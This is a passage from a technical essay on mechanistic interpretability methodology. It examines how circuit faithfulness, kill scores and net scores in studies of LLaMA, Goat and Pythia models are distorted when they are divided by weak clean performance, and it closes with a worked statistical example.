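|---|---|---|---|---|---|
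| LLaMA | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Both circuits are more accurate in Goat than in LLaMA, but less faithful. These results are compatible because accuracy measures how well the circuit's heads do the task without the other heads, while faithfulness compares them with the full model, and Goat is better at the task than LLaMA.

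Both scores support the conclusion that the base model's circuit also exists in the fine-tuned models. Random circuits of the same size had accuracies of 0.00 to 0.02 in every model, which also makes zero a reasonable lower reference for the ratio, even though guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

Prakash and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. In Goat, the LLaMA circuit falls 9 points short of the full model, which is clearly more than sampling error with 500 prompts. But the difference in circuit size is weaker evidence, because they started with 90 heads in LLaMA and 200 in Goat before removing the unimportant ones. The larger circuit is also more accurate than the smaller one in both models, by 11 points in LLaMA and 8 in Goat, so the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the larger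 circuit outperforms the full LLaMA model because it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

Their method of finding circuits also depends on clean performance. They scored each path by the relative change in the right answer's probability after patching. If a patch lowers that answer's logit by 1, a probability of 50% falls by 46% of its value, but a probability of 90% falls by only 15%, so the same path would look less important in a more confident model.

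Another of their experiments measures LLaMA's accuracy before and after a patch, which avoids dividing by two different accuracies, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of denominator. They ran Goat and LLaMA on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from Goat into LLaMA. Copying only the heads that fetch the object's name brought LLaMA up to Goat's accuracy.

This result still doesn't show that fine-tuning improved those heads, because their outputs contain the results of everything Goat computed earlier, as with any late component in a denoising experiment. Prakash and colleagues also saw a substantial gain when they copied heads that pass on the object's position, which suggests that the improvement begins earlier.

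### Circuits across training checkpoints

Clean performance changes even more during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints each. They measured logit difference on the indirect-object and gendered-pronoun tasks, and probability difference on the greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

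At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of that checkpoint's own performance. The circuit can therefore fall short by up to 0.6 if the model's logit difference is 3.0, but by only 0.06 if it is 0.3. They used 70 indirect-object prompts, so a standard deviation of 2 would give the checkpoint's average a standard error of 0.24. At a checkpoint with a logit difference of 0.3, the search could easily select edges that fit those prompts rather than the task. Tigges and colleagues call circuits from early, poorly performing checkpoints "generally not meaningful".

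They mainly conclude that the indirect-object algorithm stays the same while individual heads change. To test each step, they divided the effect of ablating the proposed heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the next step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act most directly on the answer.

They computed these ratios only after all the expected types of head had appeared in the circuit, and they left out the smallest model, which never learned the task. The conclusion therefore covers only models that can do the task. This restriction makes the comparison more trustworthy, because the remaining models ended training with similar performance and their denominators were probably not close to zero, but it also means the ratios don't show whether a weaker form of the algorithm existed before the model became competent.

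Stable performance also makes changes in individual heads easier to interpret. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to behave as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance did not fall when the head stopped, so the change is hard to explain as a side effect of a changing scale.

Weak checkpoints are more likely to have distorted some other results. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size correlated with model size, with coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but they averaged circuit size over all checkpoints, including the early ones. They also found that circuit membership fluctuated more in the two smallest models. One of these never learned the indirect-object task, so some of its fluctuation on that task may be noise in the circuit search.

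They also report a difference in sign. The Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small hurt its performance, but heads of the same type in Pythia help, because they mostly lower the wrong name's logit. Larger logits or a smaller total effect can't change the sign, but selection could explain the difference. The analysis across checkpoints kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference, which would exclude any harmful ones. Listing the effects of all heads of this type in both models would settle whether selection is the cause.

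Researchers can also track what a head attends to, which doesn't require dividing by the model's performance. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared copies of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random seeds. Heads that attend one token back emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every copy. Researchers can collect this kind of evidence even when the model can't yet do a task, but it doesn't show that the head affects any answer.

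### Collateral damage on weak control tasks

A circuit for one task may contain heads that the model needs for everything. The kill score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, the share of the total effect lost when the circuit is removed, doesn't reveal this. They therefore apply the same removal to a set of other tasks and subtract the average damage:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each control task)

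A net score near 1 means that removing the circuit destroys performance on the target task but not on the others. Each control task has its own prompts and its own total effect in the denominator. If the model can barely do a control task, that total effect is small, so the task can dominate the average.

Suppose a circuit has a kill score of 0.90 on its own task, and removing it lowers performance by 0.15 logits on each of three control tasks.

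| Control task | Total effect | Logits lost | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Copying | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Addition | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The average damage is 0.20 and the net score is 0.70. Addition accounts for 83% of the damage, although it loses no more logits than the others. If its total effect were also 3.0, the net score would be 0.85.

The formula caps the kill score at 1 on the target task but not on the control tasks. If removing the circuit reduced performance on addition by 0.9 logits, that task's kill score would be 3 and the net score would be −0.13.

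Setting negative values to zero also makes noise look like damage. Suppose the removal has no true effect on addition, and the measured loss has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The kill score then has a standard deviation of 0.33 and averages 0.13 after negative values are set to zero. With a total effect of 3.0, that average would be 0.013. If a weak control task has a negative total effect, a real loss of 0.15 logits gets a negative kill score and counts as zero in the average.

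Vaidyanathan and colleagues recognise part of this problem and don't use entity tracking as a control for GPT-2 small, because the model barely performs it. They keep two-digit addition, although the same model wrote no correct sums in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. This may not matter, because the score uses the logit difference between the right sum and a wrong one, which can be large even when the model writes neither. Publishing the total effect for each control task would show whether it matters.

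Small denominators probably don't explain all the low net scores. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG had kill scores close to the best on four of five tasks but negative net scores on three. Its highest-ranked heads also recurred across tasks, with an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for heads ranked by patching them one at a time. The overlap doesn't depend on any total effect, so it is separate evidence that the method selects general-purpose heads.

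Different methods applied to the same model and task share their denominators, so comparing their net scores is fairly safe, though a weak control still gets too much weight. Net scores for different models average over different control tasks. For either comparison, researchers can report the logits lost and the total effect on every control task, and recompute the net score without the weak controls. They can also divide the summed losses by the summed total effects, which in the example gives 0.45/6.3, or 7%, instead of 20%.

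### A full report of the two-condition example

We can now report all of these quantities side by side for the worked example. Suppose each condition has 400 prompts, and the researcher has also removed many random heads, one at a time. This time, the random heads' effects vary more in the weak condition. The Fieller intervals use the standard errors assumed earlier, which allow the head's effect to vary between prompts, while the accuracy figures assume the same shift on every prompt.

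| | Strong condition | Weak condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (chance is 50%) | 93% | 56% |
| Total effect, in logits | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy lost without the head | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Logits lost without the head | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 95% interval for the logits lost | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Fraction of the total effect | 5% | 50% |
| 95% interval for the fraction | 2% to 8% | 16% to 159% |
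| Logits lost without a random head, middle 90% | −0.03 to 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

The head stands out from random heads only in the strong condition. In the weak condition, the upper end of the range for random heads is 83% of the total effect, so 50% is unremarkable.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The head supports the right answer in both conditions | Yes, because both intervals for the logits lost exclude zero |
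| The head does more than most heads in the strong condition | Yes, because 0.15 is above the random range |
| The head does more than most heads in the weak condition | No, because 0.15 is inside the random range |
| Removing the head costs more correct answers in the weak condition | Probably, but only as a claim about accuracy |
| The head has a larger role in the weak condition | No, because the logits lost are equal and the accuracies don't cross over |
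| The head is half of the mechanism in the weak condition | No, because the interval is very wide and many random heads score as high |
| The head is specialised for the strong condition | No, because its effect is the same in both |

The claim about correct answers is based on about 12 lost answers in the weak condition and 4 in the strong one. The difference is about two standard errors, so even this modest claim needs more prompts to support it.

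The head exceeds the random range in one condition and not in the other, but this doesn't establish specialisation, because it can happen without any change in the head's own effect. The difference to explain here is that the effects of other heads are more spread out in the weak condition.

The data don't show that the head contributes equally in the two conditions either. If the two sets of prompts are independent, the difference between the effects is 0 with a 95% interval of −0.14 to 0.14 logits, and 0.14 is nearly as large as the effect. Showing that the effects differ by less than 0.05 logits would take about 2,200 prompts per condition, even if the measured difference stayed at zero. The researcher could also compare prompts with similar clean margins, which puts both conditions at the same point on the accuracy scale, but the result would apply only to those prompts.
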